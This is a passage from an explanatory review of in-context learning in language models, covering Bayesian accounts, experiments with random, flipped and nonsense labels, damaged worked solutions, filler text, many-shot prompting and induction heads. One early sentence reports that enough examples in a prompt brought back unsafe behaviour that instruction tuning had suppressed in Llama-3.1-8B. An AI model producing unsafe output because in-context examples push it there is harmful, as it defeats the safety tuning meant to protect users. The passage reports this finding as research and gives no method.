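p(next example | n examples) = Σ ρₘ Pₘᴷⁿ⁺¹ / Σ ρₘ Pₘᴷⁿ

Here ρₘ is the prior probability of task *m*, Pₘ is the probability of a typical example under that task, and *K* is how much each example influences the model. As in the three-document calculation, each example multiplies the weights again.

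Arora and colleagues tested the Bayesian formula on small networks trained on artificial documents. They fitted it to the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest with an error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the best of three formulas with no Bayesian basis. On seven instruction-tuned models, all four formulas fitted about equally well, with average errors of 0.160 to 0.168. The researchers therefore do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian.

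They also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. According to the fitted formula, tuning had made unsafe behaviour less likely at the start, but enough examples in the prompt still brought it back. Tuning seems to have changed the model's prior over tasks more than its knowledge of how to do them. None of the tests involved written solutions to mathematics problems, but a similar shift there would explain why tuned models depend less on examples. In the three-document calculation, raising the share of worked solutions from 10% to 80%, and splitting the rest evenly, would lift accuracy without examples from 10.5% to 49.5%, while the ceiling would stay at 60%.

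## Which parts of the examples matter

If examples only set the context, wrong answers in the right form should often lower accuracy only a little. Researchers test this by changing one part of the examples to make it wrong, keeping the rest, and measuring how much accuracy falls. They started with classification, where an example is just a text and its label.

### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues tested six models on classification and multiple-choice tasks, with 16 examples in each prompt. Five were base models, the largest being GPT-3. The sixth, MetaICL, was GPT-2 with extra training on few-shot prompts. Replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks.

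Random labels leave some examples correct by chance, about half of them when there are two possible labels, so Min and colleagues also tried labels that were always wrong. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-J kept 97% of the gain from examples. In classification, its score fell by nearly 10% but was still higher than with no examples.

Other parts of the examples mattered more. Swapping the example texts for unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the tests. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models had to predict the label from the text. The examples seem to have helped by showing the kind of input text and the allowed answers, which is close to how Pan and colleagues define task recognition.

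The evidence is weaker than it first looks because several of the base models did no better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could hardly lower their scores there. Later in 2022, Yoo and colleagues replied that how much correct labels matter depends on the task and the experimental set-up. Kossen and colleagues also found that the pairing of texts and labels can matter.

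Newer tests show larger losses too. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that performance fell significantly when the examples were entirely wrong. Ming Liu's *In-Context Fixation* (2026) tested base models on labelling descriptions of animals as dog, cat, bird or fish. Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B both scored 78% with eight correctly labelled examples. With random labels, which are right only a quarter of the time, Llama scored 73% but Pythia only 46%. Neither model needed the examples, since they scored 95% and 80% without any.

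When all eight examples had the same wrong label, accuracy fell to zero. Nonsense labels had a similar effect in a version of the task with only dogs and cats. With a mix of labels such as "foo" and "vex" in the prompt, the models gave "dog" a probability below 0.2% and gave the nonsense words a combined 42–67%.

Liu argues that this contradicts the Bayesian account, because nonsense labels carry no information about the task and so should not stop the model from answering "dog". But eight nonsense labels in a row are good evidence that the ninth will be nonsense too, so a model that only predicts how the document continues should behave much like this. The effect of position is harder to explain. One correct example after seven wrong ones raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, but the same example at the start of the prompt had no effect. A Bayesian learner that ignored the order of examples would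 not show this difference.

### Flipped labels

Flipping every label is a sharper test of whether models use the pairing between inputs and labels. Suppose a prompt contains four positive and four negative film reviews. If we label the positive ones "negative" and the negative ones "positive", the prompt still has the same reviews and four of each label. Only the pairing has changed, so a model that uses the examples only to recognize the task should give the same answers as before.

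Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested models on examples with flipped labels, using 16 examples per label. They scored answers against the true labels, so accuracy below 50% on a two-label task means the model is following the flipped examples. Small models barely changed their answers. Accuracy fell no lower than chance for the base GPT-3 models, but it fell to as little as 31% for base PaLM. For the tuned model text-davinci-002, it fell from 90.3% to 22.5%.

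The larger models must have used the pairing of inputs with labels, so recognition alone can't explain their answers. This doesn't conflict with the results for random labels, because the largest model in that study was the base GPT-3, which did not follow flipped labels either.

Jerry Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which are unrelated to the task. Larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM with 8 or 62 billion parameters did about as well as guessing, while the version with 540 billion did much better.

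A later study reached a more negative conclusion about small models. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, most of them instruction-tuned. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as percentages of answers that matched the true labels:

| Task | No examples | Eight correct examples | Eight flipped examples |
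|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 |
| Topic of news stories (AG News) | 76.0 | 85.6 | 43.9 |
| Whether two questions mean the same (QQP) | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 |

Krishna Kumar concludes that small models cannot flip their labels, partly because no answer was both true and consistent with the flipped examples, but flipping the labels makes such an answer impossible. The accuracies suggest that the true labels and the flipped examples both influenced the model, and that it followed neither consistently. On film reviews, it followed the flipped examples 52.6% of the time. On sentiment tasks, one flipped example lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40, so more examples might have made it follow the flipped labels more often.

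*Seeing the Unseen* (2026) gives some support for this. In detecting illicit promotion, a Mistral model relied heavily on the labels' usual meanings when it had fewer than 16 examples. With more examples, it did about as well with inverted labels as with the original ones.

On QQP, by contrast, eight examples with only wrong labels raised accuracy by 31 points, so most of the gain came from something other than pairing inputs with correct labels. Recognition and learning can evidently both occur in the same model.

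*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) compared how written definitions and examples affect models' answers. The researchers had instruction-tuned models sort political texts into categories such as "protest" and "rally", but gave each category the definition of another. When the examples kept their old labels, Mistral-7B almost never followed the new definitions, scoring 0.02 to 0.03 against them on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers relabelled the same examples to match the new definitions, the score rose to between 0.49 and 0.70.

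The model clearly followed the labels on the examples, but it may not have learned a rule from them. The researchers chose examples similar to each new text. On two of the three datasets, a simple program that picked the most common label among those examples achieved 74–93% of the gain Mistral got from having the examples in its prompt. Much of the apparent task learning could therefore be copying from similar texts.

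### Invalid steps in a chain of thought

Worked solutions have more parts to damage. Boshi Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, rewrote the steps in eight standard examples so that they no longer led logically to the answer. In one problem, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. How many are left? The two versions of the solution go roughly like this:

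| | Intact | Damaged |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Together they had 32 + 42 = 74. | The sister had 42 − 32 = 10 more than Leah. |
| Second step | After they ate 35, 74 − 35 = 39 were left. | 10 + 35 = 45, so after they ate 35, 45 − 6 = 39 were left. |
| Answer | 39 | 39 |

The damaged version calculates an unnecessary difference and then subtracts 6, a number with no basis in the problem. But each calculation is correct, the steps are about Leah's chocolates, and the final answer is right.

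The researchers also tried other kinds of damage. They scrambled the numbers and phrases within each solution, used numbers that weren't in the question, or wrote steps about a different problem, such as how long someone's hair needs to grow. The last two changes also made the final answers wrong. The table shows accuracy on 800 GSM8K problems, in per cent:

| Examples | PaLM (base) | text-davinci-002 (tuned) | Flan-PaLM (tuned) |
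|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.0 | 15.4 | 21.8 |
| Intact steps | 37.0 | 48.5 | 63.8 |
| Invalid steps | 31.8 | 39.5 | 64.4 |
| Scrambled steps | 24.1 | 23.1 | 64.2 |
| Numbers not in the question | 21.2 | 27.5 | 64.6 |
| Steps about a different problem | 16.4 | 11.0 | 64.5 |

Examples with invalid reasoning steps produced about three-quarters of the gain that valid steps did, in both PaLM and text-davinci-002. The paper's figure of 80–90% is higher because it compares total scores, which include the 15% the models scored without any steps.

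When text-davinci-002 got a problem right after examples with invalid reasoning, its own steps were nearly always sound. If the examples had taught it how to reason, it should have reasoned badly. Boshi Wang and colleagues conclude that the model could already reason and that the examples mainly showed the form the output should take.

When the steps in the examples were about a different problem, the model did copy their irrelevance. The researchers checked 20 outputs and found that 15 were irrelevant to the question, often drifting to stock subjects such as cats and dogs. This also fits the context argument, since those examples resemble a document whose solutions have nothing to do with its questions.

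### Wrong equations and unusual wording

In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) made smaller changes to the examples and tested them mainly on the 62-billion-parameter base version of PaLM. In one test, they replaced the numbers with Greek letters, so that a boy starts with α toys and gets β more. In another, they put in false statements such as 5 + 3 = 7. They also rewrote the steps in the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, as in "With 5 toys, Shawn started."

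Besides GSM8K, they used three simpler tasks: judging whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible, working out dates, and sorting numbers. These are the percentages of problems solved:

| Examples | GSM8K | Sports | Dates | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 10.1 | 71.1 | 31.6 | 46.0 |
| Intact steps | 27.4 | 93.7 | 45.2 | 60.6 |
| Placeholders for numbers, dates or activities | 25.7 | 92.1 | 37.4 | 61.8 |
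| False statements | 24.4 | 46.0 | 44.8 | 64.8 |
| Yoda's word order | 23.2 | 68.3 | 30.8 | – |

On the date task, examples with false calculations helped almost as much as correct ones, while examples in Yoda's word order didn't help at all. This is hard to explain if the model was learning how to calculate dates from the examples. It makes sense if the examples helped by resembling a familiar kind of text, because true sentences in Yoda's word order are much rarer than ordinary sentences with mistakes in them.

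The sports task is the exception. Its examples name an athlete's sport and then check whether the activity belongs to it. When the examples named the wrong sport, the score fell to 46.0%, well below the score with no steps. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh suggest that the model may have been actively producing wrong answers. It had apparently picked up how the examples related athletes to sports, not just their layout. The sports task may differ because a model can ignore a false sum and still add correctly, but its answer to a sports question depends on naming the right sport.

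Training on flawed solutions gives similar results. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), a model fine-tuned on reasoning with 70% of the digits corrupted scored only 4.3 points lower than one fine-tuned on correct reasoning. When every digit was corrupted, the score fell to 2.7%. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so these results are weak evidence about what a model can take from a prompt.

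### When examples stop helping

Even intact examples may not help recent models that can already do the task. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and other families on GSM8K and MATH. Every prompt included an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.

On GSM8K, the zero-shot prompt did better than all the few-shot prompts once the researchers corrected a scoring error. The scoring program had taken the last number in each response as the answer and often missed the number in the box. Before the correction, examples had seemed to help, mostly because they led the models to end their responses in a way the program could read. Even examples with "xxx" in place of the question and the working kept part of this benefit, provided they still ended with "So the answer is".

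With the corrected scoring, Cheng and colleagues tried several ways of choosing eight examples. Most did no better than the zero-shot prompt, and when one did better on GSM8K, the gain was often as small as 0.2 points. Examples with solutions written by stronger models worked better than the standard ones and in a few cases beat the zero-shot prompt, as when Qwen2.5-72B was given six of them on MATH. Replacing half the tokens in the examples with "XXX" usually made little difference.

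On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B made 183 errors without examples and 182 with eight, but it got only 91 of the same problems wrong both times. The examples changed which problems the model solved, which casts doubt on the researchers' conclusion that strong models tend to ignore the examples.

Three weaker models, Llama-3.2-1B and the older Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B, still scored significantly higher with examples after the correction. Cheng and colleagues think the examples supplied reasoning steps that these models struggled to produce themselves. But the examples may only have made the models more likely to write steps at all, and the scores are consistent with either explanation.

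### Why tuned models don't settle the question

Cheng and colleagues left out base models because their responses in early tests were repetitive or ignored the instruction. Examples could fix both problems. Boshi Wang and colleagues likewise dropped the original GPT-3 after finding that examples with worked steps helped it little more than examples with only answers.

A strong tuned model writes a solution almost every time, so examples can raise its score only by making the solutions better. The results on strong models are therefore good evidence that standard examples teach those models little mathematics. These results don't show how much examples help a base model that often fails to write a solution at all.

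Tuning also changes how much the content of the examples matters. Flan-PaLM is an instruction-tuned version of PaLM whose training included worked solutions to arithmetic problems. When the steps in each example were about a different problem, Flan-PaLM scored 64.5%, slightly more than with intact steps, while PaLM fell from 37.0% to 16.4%. Testing only Flan-PaLM would suggest that the content of the examples is irrelevant.

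Classification shows the same difference. MetaICL, the only model in the random-label study that had been trained on few-shot prompts, lost less than a point. Jerry Wei and colleagues found that base PaLM followed flipped labels often enough to fall below chance, but Flan-PaLM never did. Yet Flan-PaLM was better than PaLM at using "foo" and "bar" as labels. Tuning seems to have strengthened both the model's reliance on the usual meanings of words and its ability to learn new labels, so whether it makes the model follow the examples' labels more or less depends on the test.

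### Models trained to reason

Examples can worsen the performance of models trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that few-shot prompts consistently lowered R1's scores, and advised users to state the problem directly instead. Other researchers later found a similar drop in *Absurd World* (2026), which alters the rules of everyday situations. An updated R1 solved every problem without examples but only 88–98% with them, depending on the rules.

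Nearly all the models in *Absurd World* did worse with examples, not just the reasoning models. Some that were not trained to reason at length lost much more. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, fell from 89% to 67% under one set of rules. R1's score also could not have risen, because it started at 100%.

Other results are mixed. On physics problems in *Symbolic or Numerical?* (2025), examples reduced R1's calculation errors from 6 to 4, but increased them from 2 to 10 in a smaller Qwen model trained to imitate R1. The Qwen model's errors in identifying the assumptions behind a problem also rose, from 2 to 18.

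*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) found that worked examples usually helped models of this kind. On AIME 2024, one example was best or nearly best for most of them, and two or three often lowered scores. One example raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score by 467%, which is possible only if it started below 18%. That is low for a model trained on R1's solutions, so the comparison prompt may have kept it from reasoning properly.

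A model trained with rewards has learned its own way of writing long solutions, and short textbook examples may draw it towards a different style. That would fit the context argument well, but none of these tests compared short examples with examples in the model's own style.

### Where task learning is needed

Task recognition explains why random labels, invalid steps and Greek letters do so little harm, but not why large models reverse their answers after flipped labels or how they learn to use "foo" and "bar". Both of those behaviors require some form of task learning, at least under the strict definition, because the model has to use the pairing of questions and answers in the examples. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) links task recognition and task learning to different parts of the network, so they may be separate processes.

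Among the reasoning tasks, the sports task gives the best evidence that a model learned more than the format from its examples, but the model may only have been continuing a document full of errors. The other tests with damaged solutions could not have shown much learning, because the mistakes followed no rule a model could learn. A clearer test would use examples that follow a consistent new rule, such as making every answer one too high.

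*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) comes closer to such a test. In its Navigate task, the model must decide whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. The researchers swapped "yes" and "no" in the answers. Few-shot prompting alone did very badly on this version, while fine-tuning, especially on prompts that contained examples, worked much better.

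## Whether a longer prompt helps by itself

Putting solved problems before a question adds at least three things to the prompt: tokens, text about mathematics, and questions matched with their answers. Researchers who damaged the examples kept their prompts at roughly the same length, so their results show that content matters but don't show whether length also matters.

Length, related text and matching pairs each need a separate control. For length, we could replace the baker and bus problems with equally long filler, such as blank space or part of an essay. For related text, we could use unsolved problems, or solutions to unrelated problems, which look like mathematics but don't show how to answer this kind of question. For matching pairs, we could repeat the same two examples ten times and compare the result with twenty different ones, since repetition adds tokens but no new pairs. Shuffling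 the examples changes none of the three, so it shows how much accuracy varies for other reasons.

None of the experiments below applies all of these controls to a base model on reasoning problems, but several come close to applying one.

### Better predictions later in a text

Language models predict the later parts of a document better than the earlier parts. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, used this to define in-context learning very broadly. They measured the model's loss, which is −log p for the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Their score, averaged over many documents, is

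in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

A negative score means the model predicts better when it has more preceding text. With natural logarithms, a score of −0.4 means the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as probable at the later position.

*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines in-context learning as any case in which earlier text non-trivially lowers the loss on later text. For example, in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", a model needs the start of the sentence to work out what "it" refers to. Few-shot prompting is a narrow special case in which the earlier text consists of parallel pairs, such as "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci". Other cases include instructions, role descriptions and explanations of answers.

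Neither claim implies that length itself helps. The 499 tokens before the 500th come from the same document, so they may help because they are related to it, not just because there are many of them. Lampinen and colleagues exclude one possible effect of length. They compare the best predictor given all the earlier text with the best one given only the current item and its position. Because the second predictor also has the position, a gain from position alone wouldn't count. But these are ideal predictors, and a real network might still benefit from having more tokens to process.

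A falling loss also doesn't guarantee rising accuracy. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal, Singh and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro up to thousands of examples. On MATH and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell after about 125 examples, but the loss on the reference solutions did not rise. A problem can have many correct solutions, so the probability the model assigns to one of them doesn't reliably indicate how often it gets the answer right.

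### Blank and irrelevant text

*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reviews earlier tests of whether extra computation alone helps a model. Models trained to use meaningless filler tokens could solve problems with filler in place of a chain of thought. Models without this training performed worse when rows of dots replaced their written reasoning.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put thousands of irrelevant tokens between each problem's information and its question. When this filler came from Paul Graham's essays, the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 70.6% to 49.3% at 3,750 tokens and 35.5% at 26,250.

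Accuracy fell even when the models could still retrieve the problem. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could copy out the relevant text exactly for 970 of 1,000 MMLU questions, but its accuracy on them dropped by 24.2%.

Essays might distract a model, so the researchers also tried blank space. With 30,000 spaces, Llama's accuracy on GSM8K fell by at least 7% and Mistral's by 30%. They then masked the filler, which stopped the rest of the network from using it at all. The table shows accuracy with masked filler, in per cent. In the summing task, the prompt lists the values of 50 variables and the model has to add three of them:

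| Model and test | No filler | 3,750 tokens | 7,500 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 86.1 | 84.4 | 82.8 | 81.8 | 66.5 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 64.5 | 62.4 | 59.7 | 56.3 | 49.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, summing | 97.0 | 86.0 | 62.0 | 73.0 | 47.0 |

Masking the filler removes the distraction, but also any benefit from extra computation, because later tokens can't attend to what the network computed for the filler. The version closest to a few-shot prompt puts unmasked blank space before the whole problem. With 30,000 spaces, accuracy fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral.

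These results are good evidence that a much longer prompt doesn't generally improve reasoning. They are weaker evidence about ordinary few-shot prompts, because all the models were tuned and the shortest filler was 3,750 tokens, longer than GPT-3's context window. A few hundred extra tokens could have a different effect.

Gemini 2.0 was one clear exception. Blank space raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 83.2% to between 89.4% and 91.8%, while GPT-4o lost 7 to 8.5 points on the same test. Du and colleagues don't explain the rise. The starting score looks low, since the older Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 90.6% on GSM8K with four examples in tests by Agarwal and colleagues. The blank space may have changed how Gemini 2.0 answered rather than improving its arithmetic.

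### Placeholder text that raised a score

A more striking exception involves Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model that did best with bare questions. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, had found that reinforcement learning with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. They then tried a meaningless prompt. As the Spurious Rewards team's *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes, they put a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum", the mock Latin that designers use to fill a page, before each question. It beat every sensible prompt they tried:

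| Prompt | MATH-500 (%) | Responses with a readable answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's default instruction | 49.4 | 78.9 |
| The label "Math Problem:" | 55.8 | 72.1 |
| Instruction from SimpleRL-Zoo | 63.2 | 85.4 |
| A longer, more detailed instruction | 61.6 | 93.1 |
| Placeholder text | 68.8 | 84.1 |

The placeholder made answers more accurate as well as easier to find. If unreadable answers always count as wrong, 63% of readable responses were correct with the default prompt and 82% with the placeholder.

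Length is still an unlikely explanation. The detailed instruction was about as long as the placeholder but scored seven points lower, and other randomly chosen placeholder texts did not always help.

A better explanation may be that the default prompt was hurting the model's performance. Alibaba's template had a similar effect in the tests described earlier, and the same model's score on bare questions in those tests was almost identical to the 68.8% it scored with the placeholder text. The two studies used different set-ups, but the placeholder text may have done little more than remove the effect of a bad instruction.

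Small changes to the prompt can also change how this model answers. It often writes Python code in its solutions and predicts the output, although it can't run the code. *Spurious Rewards* found that adding "Let's solve this using Python" raised the model's score by 15 points. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found that the model got stuck in a loop in about 20% of its MATH-500 responses. The placeholder might have led to more code or less repetition, but we can't tell which from the accuracy scores.

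The model may also have seen much of the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with imperfect rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) treats contaminated test data as a reason to distrust gains from random rewards. A prompt that helps a model recall familiar problems may not help it solve new ones, so the placeholder result is weak evidence about base models in general.

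One relevant example seems to work better than mock Latin on this model. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, one problem with a solution written by the model raised its MATH-500 score from 51.0% to 75.4%. This example also did much better than Qwen's official set of examples.

Researchers also report such effects for models other than Qwen2.5-Math. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) cites work in which long meaningless sequences improved performance on certain tasks, and attributes gains in reasoning to shifts in the network's activations. On that account, the gains depend on how particular tokens change the activations, not on how many tokens there are.

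### Related text and repeated pairs

Problems listed without solutions are a useful control because they add related text but no new question-answer pairs. Agarwal and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro long lists of such problems. On MATH-500, these prompts worked as well as or better than prompts that included human-written solutions to the same problems. The researchers suggest that the solutions may be redundant because the model saw so much mathematics in pretraining, which fits the view that examples help a model locate a task it already knows.

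However, the researchers added four solved examples after the unsolved problems to show the output format. The result therefore shows that further solutions added little, but the model may still have needed some.

On eight tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, solutions did help. The average was 72.1% with three human-written examples, 77.1% with many unsolved problems, and 83% with many problems and solutions that the model had written itself. More related text apparently added about five points, and solutions another six. The comparison is imperfect because the human-written examples were also in a different style.

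In the earlier tests of damaged reasoning, by contrast, solutions to unrelated problems made the prompts much longer but helped PaLM little more than answers alone did.

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether length alone helps by repeating the same 25 examples until the prompt contained up to 1,000. The task was translating English into Bemba, a language spoken mainly in Zambia that the model knew poorly. Repeating examples barely changed performance. Adding different examples kept improving it, and the full set of 997 gave a score 15.3 points higher than a single example, so the benefit came from new information. But Bemba translation depends on vocabulary that the model may lack, so the result may not carry over to arithmetic, where a base model often needs only to recognize the task.

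Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, ran a similar control on reasoning. They kept every question and final answer but replaced all the solutions with a copy of the first one. This kept the prompt's format and roughly its length. They tested two Qwen3 models, which are trained to reason at length, on geometry problems from MATH:

| Model and solutions | 16 examples (%) | 128 examples (%) |
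|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, matching solutions | 57.6 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, one solution repeated | 57.6 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, matching solutions | 66.2 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, one solution repeated | 67.0 | 70.6 |

Chung and colleagues conclude that the models learned procedures from the matching solutions, but the evidence is thin. The MATH test set has 479 geometry problems, so the gaps at 128 examples amount to about 6 problems for the smaller model and 12 for the larger one. Going from 16 to 128 examples also raised the smaller model's score almost as much with the repeated solution (8.1 points) as with matching solutions (9.4 points).

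Most of that model's gain therefore did not depend on the solutions matching the questions. It could have come from the extra questions, their correct answers or the extra length. The experiment did not test filler text of the same length, which would have helped separate these explanations.

Reordering the same examples can change a model's score. Chung and colleagues used a separate model, which represents texts as points in space, to arrange 16 number theory examples so that each led smoothly to the next. Qwen3-14B scored 85.4% with this order and 79.3% with one that changed direction abruptly. With 128 examples, the gap was less than a point. A difference of a few points between two prompts may therefore come from the order of the examples rather than from length, related text or matching pairs.

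### Hundreds of examples

Once context windows had grown to a million tokens, Agarwal and colleagues could test whether the gains continued beyond the hundred or so examples that GPT-3 could take. The results depended heavily on the task:

- Translation into Bemba improved almost steadily up to 997 examples. So did a task with strings of 20 binary digits, in which the model has to say at each digit whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. There, accuracy was still rising at 8,192 examples.
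- On planning problems about delivering packages, an early version of Gemini 1.5 Pro improved quickly up to 10 examples and then levelled off. A later version rose from 42% to 62%.
- On MATH-500, human-written solutions helped most at about 125 examples, and more lowered accuracy. With solutions the model had written itself, accuracy levelled off at about 25 examples and stayed roughly five points higher.
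- News summaries got worse after 50 examples, and the model sometimes invented dates and times.

Many examples also helped the model learn unusual labels. The researchers rotated the labels in a set of financial texts, so that "negative" became "neutral", "neutral" became "positive" and "positive" became "negative". The model was far less accurate with these labels than with normal ones when it saw few examples, but almost as accurate when it saw many. As with flipped labels, these gains must have come from the pairing of texts with labels. They support the suggestion that small models might also follow flipped labels more often if they saw more than eight examples.

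*MatheMagic* (2025) tested rule learning in mathematics by changing the rules and giving models between 0 and 512 examples. Scores started at around 20%. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano improved steadily up to about 32 examples and then levelled off, while the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did not learn the rules. The prompts grew by the same amount for every model, so length alone can't explain why only some improved.

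On ordinary mathematics problems, more worked examples help some models and not others. Chung and colleagues averaged accuracy over five random orders of the examples. The last column is 128 examples for number theory and 90 for geometry, and all figures are percentages:

| Model and test | Source of solutions | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 90 or 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | Data set | 86.3 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 91.2 |
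| Qwen3-14B, number theory | The model itself | 89.3 | 92.2 | 93.3 | 94.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | Data set | 58.4 | 59.0 | 57.7 | 57.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | Data set | 23.6 | 22.2 | 26.0 | 32.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | The model itself, all wrong | 35.6 | 35.9 | 35.6 | 36.1 |

The Qwen2.5 and Llama models here are instruction-tuned. Qwen2.5 gained nothing from more examples. Llama's average rose, but its scores varied so much with the order of the examples that the trend is uncertain.

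The last row is the most informative for the context argument. Llama did better with 16 of its own solutions, all with wrong answers, than with a longer prompt containing 90 correct solutions from the data set. Its own solutions can't have taught it the right answers, and adding more of them made almost no difference. They probably helped by showing it a style of solution that it could easily continue.

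Chung and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason benefit from more examples while others mostly don't, but their results include exceptions. On questions about detective novels, Qwen3-14B's score fell from 76.0% with 16 examples to 72.7% with 128. GPT-5.2, a stronger reasoning model, scored about 76% on geometry regardless of the number of examples.

Longer prompts didn't improve accuracy by making the model write more, either. On geometry, going from 16 examples to 128 raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy by about seven points but shortened its written reasoning by 24%.

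Examples with longer answers may give a model more to learn from. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) compared prompts with 4 to 128 random examples and found that tasks with open-ended answers tended to keep improving, which it suggests is because those answers are longer and contain more information. But on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Qwen2.5-7B fell from best to worst among the models as the number of examples rose from 4 to 128.

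### Longer solutions in the examples

A prompt can also be longer because each example contains more reasoning. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, Yandex's team tested this on several base models by keeping the few-shot format and varying the length of the worked solutions. Longer solutions generally raised scores on MATH-500, although the effect varied by model.

Longer example solutions also show the model that a long solution should come next, so this result isn't clear evidence that prompt length itself helps. On harder problems, the team found that examples could restrict how long the model reasoned, so they gave no examples on contests such as AIME and let the model determine the length. If the extra tokens in the prompt were helping, it would be unclear why examples become limiting on hard problems. The limitation makes sense if the model copies the length of the solutions it sees,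 because a length that suits MATH-500 may be too short for AIME.

To test this directly, one could pad short solutions with filler until the prompt was as long as one with detailed solutions. If the model still wrote short responses and scored lower, the benefit of detailed solutions would have to come from their reasoning, not the number of tokens.

In Yandex's tests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air did much worse without examples, so for these models even examples that restrict the length of the reasoning may be better than none.

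## How the network uses examples to produce an answer

Accuracy scores often can't show whether a model learned something from its examples or only recognised a familiar kind of text, because both can lead to the same answers. So researchers also change numbers inside the network while it runs and measure how the answer shifts.

A transformer keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and every layer adds to it:

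vector after a layer = vector before it + outputs of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward block

After the final layer, the model turns the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token. The feed-forward block works on each token separately, so only attention heads can move information between tokens. A head computes a query vector at the current token and compares it with a key vector at every earlier token. The better the key matches the query, the more the head copies from that earlier token's value vector, which holds the information the token contributes.

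### Induction heads

Induction heads continue repeated sequences. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, an induction head makes B more likely when A appears again. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al.) describes two heads that do this together. The first copies information about each token into the next one, so B also holds information about A. When A appears again, the second head finds that information and copies B.

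After a model formed induction heads, for example, it got better at completing "Dursleys" when the name reappeared in the opening of the first Harry Potter book. It got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues removed individual heads from small models. In models built only from attention layers, almost all of the improvement between early and late tokens came from induction heads. They also altered the design so that a single layer could do what normally takes two. After this change, one-layer models, which had gained little from earlier text, also improved with context.

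For large models, the evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning was mainly correlational. Both appear abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, but some other change at that point could explain both. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues analysed a simplified task in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) and found that the training time needed to form an induction head grows with the square of the input length.

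Matching exact repetitions is not enough for few-shot prompts, because the new question differs from the earlier ones. Olsson and colleagues suggest that similar attention heads can match items that are alike but not identical.

### Task vectors and function vectors

A single vector can have much of the same effect as a set of examples. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) took the hidden state at the last token of a few-shot prompt and inserted it while the model processed a prompt without examples, which raised accuracy substantially.

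Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced a similar vector to a small number of attention heads. They first ran the model on correct examples, such as words paired with their opposites, and averaged each head's output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so that the pairs followed no pattern. Finally, they replaced one head's output with its earlier average and measured

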